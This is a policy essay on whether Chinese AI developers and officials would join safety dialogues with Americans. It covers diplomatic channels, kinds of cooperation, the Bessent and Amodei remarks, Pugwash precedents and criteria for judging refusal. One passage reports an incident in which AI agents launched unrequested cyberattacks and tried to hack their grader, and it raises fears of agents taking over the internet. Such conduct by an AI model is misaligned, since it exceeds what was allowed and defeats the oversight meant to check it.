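# Would Chinese AI developers and officials talk with Americans about AI safety? The evidence on willingness and refusal

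## The two countries' AI developers and the channels through which they can talk

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. Companies in both countries build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and officials in both have warned that people could misuse such models or lose control of them. Many people in American AI policy nonetheless believe that China will not cooperate on AI safety, and some treat that as a reason not to ask it to.

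A safety dialogue is a discussion between American AI researchers or officials and their Chinese counterparts about the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. It need not lead to any agreement. The question is whether the Chinese counterparts would accept if Americans proposed one, and how anyone else would know.

Whether Chinese developers and officials would cooperate depends a lot on what they are asked to do. People use the word "cooperation" for small favours, such as asking an engineer at DeepSeek to compare notes on testing methods, and for much larger requests, such as asking Xi Jinping to cap the size of Chinese training runs.

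### The American side

The most important American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among these firms. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls and complained that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A Chinese lab would presumably read an invitation from Anthropic with this position in mind.

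In government, the US Treasury leads the AI talks with China, though it has never had a major role in AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing on the coming dialogue, explains that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that President Trump had put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of. Bessent has a small staff, and many agencies want to take part. Several are White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had a large part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models.

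The people in the U.S. government who know most about testing advanced AI models work elsewhere, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political support is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had previously worked at Anthropic.

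### The Chinese side

Four Chinese developers come up often. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen family. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

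Many other Chinese companies also develop AI models. Gul lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others with their own model families, and even Meituan, a food-delivery business, released a competitive model in June 2026. Nobody can speak for all the Chinese labs in a dialogue. If DeepSeek turned down a meeting, Alibaba might still accept one, and Zhipu's acceptance would not commit Moonshot.

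Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute rather than a commercial developer. Asia Society counts it among a few Chinese institutions building a real ability to evaluate models. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that arranges meetings and visits between Chinese and foreign safety researchers, and Asia Society calls it the most active connector between the two countries' safety communities. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, another go-between, runs a long-standing dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

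Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States. The Commerce Ministry describes the first AI dialogue as part of those negotiations, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks more generally. Neither ministry regulates the labs, which answer mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China. That agency requires security assessments from companies before they offer generative AI to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles planning.

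According to Asia Society's briefing, China has no single body that both specialises in frontier risk and has authority across these domains. The closest it has to a counterpart for CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, and does no testing of its own, though several members do. Asia Society also observes that US officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings where Chinese experts were present.

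### How close the best models are

In late November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese AI models could lag American ones by up to nine months. The estimate reflects recent pressures on Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Zhipu missed the November date for its next flagship model, partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation. Since 19 November a US rule has also restricted Chinese firms' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

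A nine-month lag would be somewhat longer than usual for China. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The gap also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in tests of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing institutes, found that the same model performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

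Chinese state media tend to measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure and the nine-month figure can both be right. If each new generation of models raises scores by only a few percent, a gap of a few percent can take most of a year to close.

Chinese labs are behind American ones, but close enough to face the same problems. An open-weight Chinese model may well be able to do by next autumn what a frontier American model can do this winter, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Both countries therefore have something to talk about, but the small gap also gives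 some Americans a reason for reluctance, because a careless conversation might shorten a lead of only several months.

### Four channels

Diplomats sort talks by who is in the room.

Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as Bessent's meetings with He Lifeng. Only Track 1 can produce a commitment in a government's name, such as a hotline or a treaty. But an American negotiator cannot promise what OpenAI will do with its next model, because the government's testing arrangements with the labs are voluntary. Chinese negotiators have a similar problem inside their own state. Asia Society points out that the commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks but have no authority to make China's military, security and planning bodies comply.

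The briefing calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, few people have both the technical knowledge to test a frontier model and the authority to make commitments. An official meeting can therefore have the full support of both presidents and still include no one who can say at what point a capability becomes dangerous.

Track 1.5 talks are unofficial talks that some officials attend in a private capacity. Their attraction is deniability, since an official can suggest an idea and report the other side's reaction back home without anyone having to stand by the idea afterwards. For the same reason, nothing an official says there commits their ministry.

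Track 2 dialogues, such as the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue, bring together scholars, former officials, company staff and other private citizens, but not serving officials. Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Topics for track IIs* that these meetings can spread good practice among developers and be a step towards international institutions. Participants might, for instance, compare experience with testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or draft a list of things no developer should do. Governments and companies are free to ignore the results.

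Guest and Williams also warn that participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems, or might reveal how far their own country has got. Safety knowledge and capability knowledge overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly, makes a system easier to steer and so reduces some risks, but it also makes the system more useful, including for military purposes. Guest and Williams recommend choosing the agenda carefully, and they think that plenty of worthwhile topics carry little of this risk.

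Lab-to-lab contact is direct exchange between AI developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, without governments as go-betweens. Company staff also attend Track 2 meetings, but they do so as individuals, while in lab-to-lab contact they represent their companies. More than in the other channels, the people with technical expertise are close to those with the authority to act on it. Small teams inside the labs hold the knowledge of how to build and test frontier models, and a lab that hears a good idea can quickly change its own testing. But it cannot bind either government or its competitors, of which China has dozens. Guest and Williams also note that developers might be wary of letting employees attend even a Track 2 event, for fear that they would give away company secrets.

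Willingness or refusal to talk in one channel doesn't imply the same in the others. The Chinese government could call off an official meeting while professors at Tsinghua continued theirs, and a friendly workshop between researchers is weak evidence about what the Cyberspace Administration would permit.

### Five things "cooperation" can mean

The other half of the request is what the asker wants. In rising order of demand, it might be any of these:

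1. Exchanging views: each side tells the other which risks worry it and why.
2. Sharing safety research: one side hands over methods or results that the other can use.
3. Warning of incidents: each side promptly tells the other when one of its models has caused serious harm or is about to.
4. Testing jointly: evaluators from both countries examine the same model, or run the same tests and compare what they find.
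5. Agreeing to limits: both sides accept constraints on what they build or how fast they build it, with some way of checking.

Exchanging views takes a flight and a few days. Sharing research is riskier because safety research overlaps with capability research. Warning of an incident means admitting a failure to a rival, perhaps while it is still happening, and requires staff and procedures. In September 2026 the United States proposed a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By November Bessent was describing the channel as something both countries planned to set up, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public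 statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Access to models for joint testing is much harder to arrange between rivals than between allies. The British and American institutes could examine Kimi K3 together because they are allies with an established habit of working together. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily hear this as a bid for sensitive American technology. Access is also uneven, because anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their best models.

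Limits are the hardest to agree on, because each side must give up something valuable in reliance on the other's promise. They include pacing, which means slowing or coordinating the speed of frontier AI development. Asia Society expects the first year or two of talks to produce a loose mix of technical exchanges and political oversight rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also expects narrow measures on risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It includes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, only in its most optimistic scenario.

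Willingness to discuss AI safety is weak evidence of willingness to accept limits or inspections. A Chinese scientist who spends two days discussing loss of control does not show whether Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres. Rejecting limits is also weak evidence of refusing to talk. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow down AI development on the ground that this would help China catch up, but also that Bessent proposed a system of incident warnings to He Lifeng. Trump's opposition to a slowdown therefore does not mean that Americans refuse to discuss AI safety, and the same reasoning applies to a Chinese official who rejects limits but agrees to a meeting.

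## From distrust of Beijing to the claim that Chinese labs will not talk

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a short reason why the United States could not slow down AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was talking about pausing, which is a much bigger request than a meeting. But many Americans go further, from distrust of the Chinese Communist Party to the belief that Chinese labs are unavailable for any kind of safety dialogue. People rarely spell the reasoning out. It seems to go roughly like this:

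1. Americans cannot trust the Chinese party-state.
2. The party-state controls Chinese AI companies and researchers.
3. So assurances from those companies and researchers are worthless.
4. So the companies and researchers are unavailable for dialogue.

### Where the argument breaks

Americans have good reason to distrust Beijing. In 2015 Xi Jinping said in the White House Rose Garden that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Within a few years China had put missiles on some of them. But trust depends on the subject. An American who would never again believe Xi about islands can still reasonably believe that he does not want a runaway AI system in Chinese computer networks, because that would hurt him.

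The party also has real control over companies. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and many large private firms have party committees. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. No Chinese lab would keep up a dialogue that the party wanted to end. But neither this control nor distrust of the party is evidence of which dialogues the party wants. Its control could even make Chinese commitments more useful in one respect, because a promise with Xi's full backing could probably bind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all at once.

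Some assurances from Chinese labs have value because outsiders can check them. If a DeepSeek engineer says that a certain test catches models that hide dangerous abilities, an American engineer can run the test. If Alibaba says that one of its open-weight models refuses to help with bioweapons, outsiders can test that too. But they have no way to check an assurance that a company has no secret project for the army.

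The last step, concluding that Chinese labs will not talk, does not follow, because dishonest people may still be willing to meet. Someone who plans to deceive often has a strong reason to talk, as a dishonest used-car dealer does with a customer.

The argument is appealing partly because it conflates three complaints about the Chinese: that they will not talk, will not speak frankly, and will not keep their promises.

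Only an invitation can really test whether they will talk. If they won't, that channel is closed, however honest they might have been.

A lack of frankness is much more likely. An engineer at Moonshot would probably not describe an embarrassing failure to someone from Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineer would be guarded too. Guarded conversations can still be worth having. If an American lab found that a common training method taught models to deceive their testers, it would benefit from Chinese labs knowing this even if they offered nothing in return, because people all over the world run Chinese models.

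Distrust of Beijing is a serious objection to an agreement on the pace of AI development, but a weak one to a two-day workshop. Scientists who exchange views on loss of control make no promises that could be broken, and a shared testing method works or fails regardless of whether the two sides trust each other. Incident warnings depend more on good faith, because a government can withhold bad news. Agreed limits on AI development depend on it almost entirely, unless each side can check what the other is doing.

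### Bessent's other remarks

Bessent had been warning about China for months. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, treated this as part of a harder American tone before talks. A week later, he told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models and that the way to respond was more open-source development at home (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete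 with China*).

The next day, Bessent said in a statement quoted by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop* that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", and that he expected the discussions to cover both open and closed models. Bessent was about to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

Bessent expressed both distrust of Beijing and willingness to talk in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said in the speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That goes some way beyond an exchange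 of views, and although Bessent plainly distrusts the Chinese government, he never treated that as a reason not to talk.

"The Chinese won't pause" is also ambiguous. It could mean that China would carry on if America paused alone, which is very probably true and which few people in the debate deny. Or it could mean that China would reject a pause that bound both countries. This second reading is a prediction about an offer that the Trump administration, which opposes slowing down, has not made.

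Americans have mostly used the claim against other Americans. ChinaTechNews notes that Trump aimed similar warnings largely at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives earlier examples. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, in an essay against safety regulation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that Washington's policymakers and most of its think tanks have adopted winner-takes-all thinking.

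The claim that Chinese labs will not talk could still be true, even though the people making it had something to gain. But their arguments were about what Congress or the White House should do, and repeating them for years has not shown how a Chinese lab would respond to an invitation.

### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after the Breitbart event, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for both cooperation with China and measures to hold it back. Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work has time to catch up. His first reason is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer. His second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents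 carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposes three steps for pacing, which he says does not mean halting training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

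His remarks on China itself are much harsher. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects linked to the party to run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent and, if those risks do not materialise, to give China the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also called for continued restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and wrote in the same essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

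Amodei can consistently support both chip restrictions and an agreement with China. If the American lead is the amount of time American labs can spend on safety without falling behind, chip restrictions protect that time and an agreement would add to it. But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and recent estimates put Chinese models at most about nine months behind. Unless the lead grows substantially, most of the time he wants would have to come from China slowing down as well.

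The plan looks different from Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that there was an obvious question for China. If the United States wants help with frontier safety while limiting China's access to the computing power that frontier work needs, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI, and that America mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese lab that joined a pacing arrangement on those terms would be agreeing to stay behind.

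Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep pace with China, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a better model turns into better drones without the factories and minerals to build them. Bauschard also worries that an overwhelming American lead could make China's leaders think they are running out of time and tempt them to act while they still can. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, uses the international relations term for this problem, the security dilemma. One country takes steps it regards as defensive, its rival sees aggression and responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

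Amodei has since turned to domestic rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his follow-up essay, which has five principles for AI legislation. They include testing and auditing, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems.

### The replies from China

The Chinese foreign ministry answered on 14 September, and many English-speaking readers could easily have taken the answer for a refusal. In *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He spoke after the heads of leading labs had called for a slowdown, according to Xinhua. If he was replying to them, he seems to be dismissing worries about AI as scaremongering, and Curi and Caputo took him to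 be pushing back on the calls to slow down.

The Chinese version gives a different impression. According to Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a reporter had asked Guo about American AI companies that called China's AI development a threat to the United States. The phrase that Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". In the Chinese version, Guo was objecting to Americans who describe China as a threat, and he did not deny that AI is dangerous. He also said that all parties should work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial, which is standard diplomatic language and commits China to very little.

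A day earlier, a Global Times editorial quoted by ABC News had been blunter, calling Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It too objected to the parts of the essay that would hold China back. An editorial is weaker evidence than a ministry's statement, and neither was a reply to an invitation, because Amodei had not proposed a meeting to anyone in particular.

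Other Chinese figures sounded more welcoming that week. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His article was about China's own system and did not propose talks, but it makes it harder to believe that Chinese officials regard AI risk as an American invention.

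A Chinese official could use the same four-step argument to reach the wrong conclusion about American labs. The official would reason that China cannot trust Washington, which is trying to cut off its chips, and that the American government has power over American companies. The leading companies openly say they want China to stay behind, so the official would take their talk of safety as a cover for containment and see no point in inviting them to anything. A Global Times editorial made most of this argument. But ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety, even though both restrict access to their products there and want to protect the American lead. Hostility toward the other country therefore does not show that a lab is unwilling to talk, whether the lab is American or Chinese.

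Bessent's reasoning about pausing also applies from China's side. Trump said the same week that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese planner who heard this would have good reason to conclude that the Americans won't pause, and that China therefore can't.

### Better reasons for scepticism

Sceptics have stronger arguments than the four-step one.

Even if Party control does not keep Chinese participants away from a meeting, it could mean that Americans reveal more than they learn. Chinese participants may need permission to attend, may know which subjects to avoid, and may have to report back on what they heard. Americans from private companies will probably talk more freely. A candid remark about how an American lab's monitoring failed could reach the Chinese military, while the Americans heard only a prepared statement. This is a good reason to exclude some people and some topics from meetings.

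Verification is a harder problem. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, and a lab can copy a finished model onto a few drives. If both countries agreed to slow down, a Chinese lab that cheated with the state's protection would have much less to fear from press leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits than an American lab that cheated. Until someone fully solves this problem, a sceptic can reasonably reject any pacing agreement that relies on trusting China to comply.

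Sceptics also suspect that China would use talks to get something else. Curi and Caputo report that the September meetings in New York covered AI along with trade and rare earths. When the same negotiators handle all of these, the Chinese side can easily offer safety cooperation in return for chips, or withhold it until the chips arrive. China might also prolong the talks so that its labs could catch up if American labs slowed down in the meantime. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that winning is what counts.

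The worry about chips is reasonable, and American negotiators can meet it by refusing to trade chips for cooperation on safety. The worry about time applies to a slowdown but hardly to talks, because American labs can keep working while their staff attend a workshop. More importantly, both worries assume that the Chinese would take part in talks, so someone who expects Beijing to drag out negotiations to win chips cannot consistently believe that Beijing refuses to negotiate.

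Sceptics also question Chinese motives. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, and some Western safety advocates took them as a sign that Beijing might welcome a treaty. Sceptics familiar with Chinese technology circles thought this was wishful. They argued that the rules were meant to keep order at home, and that regulating AI domestically no more implies a willingness to accept a treaty than regulating nuclear power stations implies a willingness to give up warheads. On their view, Chinese scientists have also learned which phrases please Western colleagues and journals, so a mention of safety in a paper may be weak evidence of concern. They added that a scientist who urged a senior official to accept foreign limits on AI, just as Washington was restricting China's access to chips, would look foolish.

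These warnings are useful, but they rest largely on personal impressions, and other people who know China well had different ones. Some had found the Chinese public quite receptive to the subject. Others thought that senior officials, many of whom trained as engineers, might listen to a technical argument about safety more readily than Western politicians do. The most interesting objection is that, even if the cynical account of Beijing's motives is right, a government that restricts chatbots because it fears unrest has a reason to want American chatbots restricted too. It could see the appeal of a deal without worrying about human extinction. The dispute was about treaties, and both camps could agree that a Chinese engineer might discuss testing methods informally.

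### Talking without trust

The best reply to the sceptics is that talks can happen without trust, though each side must want something the other can help with.

Goldstein and Salib argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response once DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's reasoning models. They reason that American caution alone will not keep the country safe if it cannot count on staying far ahead. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), recommends that the two governments start by defining their urgent safety concerns and sharing research, and expects them to keep competing as they do this. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could "create political space" simply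 by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

The shared interest may be weaker than it looks. Trump talks mainly about winning, and Chinese officials may think that Americans exaggerate the danger to hold China back. But these doubts are also a reason to talk, since the two sides can hardly find out how far they agree about the danger without discussing it.

Governments have held talks with governments they distrusted before, under worse conditions. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that can work between rivals who trust each other very little. The closest precedent in that history for a safety dialogue is the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists that began in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising eight months earlier. Twenty-two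 scientists came to the first conference, including seven Americans, three Soviets and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. The Americans knew that the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

Missile defence is the best example of the meetings' usefulness. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Soviet participants found the idea perverse, because they couldn't see how it could be wrong to defend one's own cities. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when President Johnson and his defence secretary made it to him in person. But Soviet and American scientists kept discussing it, and in May 1972 the two countries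 signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Missile defences were expensive and did not work very well, and by then the Americans had started building their own, which gave Moscow another reason to want limits. But the Soviet scientists, who were controlled by the state and could promise nothing on its behalf, came to the meetings for years and took home an argument that their government eventually accepted. In 1967 the Soviet premier himself rejected limits on missile defence, so an observer could have concluded that the Soviets would never accept them, but they did within five years.

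The Soviet Union remained untrustworthy after signing the treaty. It violated the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and admitted this in 1989. American satellites had spotted the radar years before, so the United States had not needed to rely on Soviet honesty.

The comparison is weakest here, because a secret training run is much harder to spot from space than a radar the size of a large building. Biological weapons may be a closer match for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a month before the missile treaty was signed. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The Pugwash precedent therefore supports holding talks but not relying on unverified limits.

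Many Pugwash scientists were academics or government advisers with no product to sell, whereas the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that compete for the same customers. Governments can also close a channel like this. China stopped sending scientists to Pugwash in the early 1960s and did not resume until the 1980s.

The Cold War scientists also had more time. Ruina and Gell-Mann gave their paper in India eight years before the treaty. Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.

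## What would count as evidence of refusal

If Amodei is right that there may be only a year or so to act, it matters whether Chinese labs have turned Americans down or have never been asked. The two look the same from outside because no meeting takes place in either case. It helps to define refusal before looking at the record, since people who define it afterwards tend to pick the definition that suits them.

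### Five conditions

A lab or ministry, in either country, has refused a safety dialogue only if all of these are true:

1. Someone made it a specific offer.
2. The offer reached a person with the authority to accept it.
3. The terms were feasible.
4. The recipient had enough time to answer.
5. The recipient said no, or clearly chose not to reply.

A specific offer says who would meet, roughly when and where, and what they would discuss. Much of what sounds like American outreach is less specific. In May 2026 OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could lead a new global AI body, with China potentially taking part, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* Lehane was speaking to journalists, so no one in China had any obligation to respond. A specific offer would be something like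 inviting Zhipu's head of safety testing to spend two days in Singapore in March, comparing notes with three people from OpenAI on how to test models for hacking ability.

It is easy to overlook whether the person invited had the authority to accept. A young researcher at Alibaba who gets an email from someone at Anthropic probably can't agree to a meeting between the two companies, and may think it wisest not to reply. A refusal by China's Foreign Ministry doesn't count as a refusal by DeepSeek unless the ministry also told DeepSeek not to take part.

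Terms are feasible if a willing recipient could meet them. Travel limits can make a meeting in San Francisco impossible for an engineer who would happily join a video call. The agenda matters too. Guest and Williams list technical topics that reveal little about how to build stronger models, such as spotting when an AI system is behaving in unusual and possibly dangerous ways, or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. A lab that turned down a workshop on those topics would be refusing a real dialogue, whereas nearly every lab would refuse to let a foreign rival examine its unreleased model.

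Many replies will be conditional acceptances, such as a Chinese lab agreeing to come if chip controls are on the agenda. American labs attach conditions as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a possible pause in frontier development, but only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. If a condition counts as a refusal, all three have refused to pause. Some conditions do amount to a refusal, though. A Chinese lab that would attend a workshop only after Washington lifted every chip restriction would be asking for something no American lab can deliver.

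A lab might need a few weeks to reply, and a ministry several months. Silence is clear evidence of refusal only when the sender knows the message arrived, has sent a reminder, and has let a stated deadline pass.

The absence of talks shows nothing about willingness if nobody proposed any. Treating a Chinese lab as unwilling because it sent no invitation of its own would also mean treating every American lab that hasn't invited DeepSeek as unwilling.

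### The commission that could not get its meetings

In July 2026 several large Chinese technology companies apparently turned away a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. In *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (USCC, 2026), the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said that the delegation had failed to get many of the meetings it sought, including with some leading technology companies, and that this was "itself a data point". Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, called it a cold shoulder and cited analysts who saw Beijing becoming more selective in its AI diplomacy.

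The delegation's failure to secure meetings is a data point, as Kuiken says, but it meets the five conditions poorly. The delegation did ask for meetings, and senior executives could presumably have granted them, perhaps after checking with officials. But the commission's statement on its return did not name the companies or say when it had approached them, and failing to "secure" a meeting could mean a refusal, no reply or a scheduling conflict. USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) also describes a much broader mission than a safety dialogue. The delegates wanted to gather facts for Congress on subjects ranging from AI to regional security.

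The terms of the visit were the biggest problem. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), a commentary published on the state-run China Economic Net, pointed out that the commission had urged Washington in 2025 to tighten technology export controls. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了*, quoted David Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China. He said that anything a Chinese company told the commission could appear in its annual report and become a reason for the next round of restrictions. The delegation also arrived as the US government was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company could be keen to discuss loss of control with other engineers and still not want to meet this delegation.

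Others in China did meet it, including officials, think tanks and some industry representatives. Guancha reported that China's embassy in Washington welcomed the visit and said China was always open to exchanges with Congress. So the embassy and the companies responded differently to the same delegation. Responses also seem to depend on which Americans are asking. A Senate delegation that met Premier Li Qiang in May planned to tour technology companies, according to China Daily (2026), and USCBC (2026) announced that board members of the US-China Business Council visited innovative private companies in Hangzhou in September. Neither trip was about AI safety, but they make it hard to argue that Chinese technology firms simply avoid Americans.

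### Stronger and weaker evidence

Few real cases will meet all five conditions neatly, so it helps to rank the kinds of evidence roughly and pair each with the innocent explanation to rule out first.

The best evidence of refusal is a documented offer that the recipient declined with reasons. Outsiders can read the offer and judge whether it was fair. The recipient may have objected only to something incidental, such as the host, the date or another guest. The inviter can test this by fixing the problem and asking again. A lab that then keeps raising new objections is probably not interested.

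Withdrawing from agreed talks comes next. Withdrawal must be deliberate, because the party had already agreed to talk, but the dispute behind it may have nothing to do with the subject of the talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended its climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones. China was still interested in the climate, and those talks resumed that November. The military talks did not resume for more than a year. A withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence of refusal the longer it lasts.

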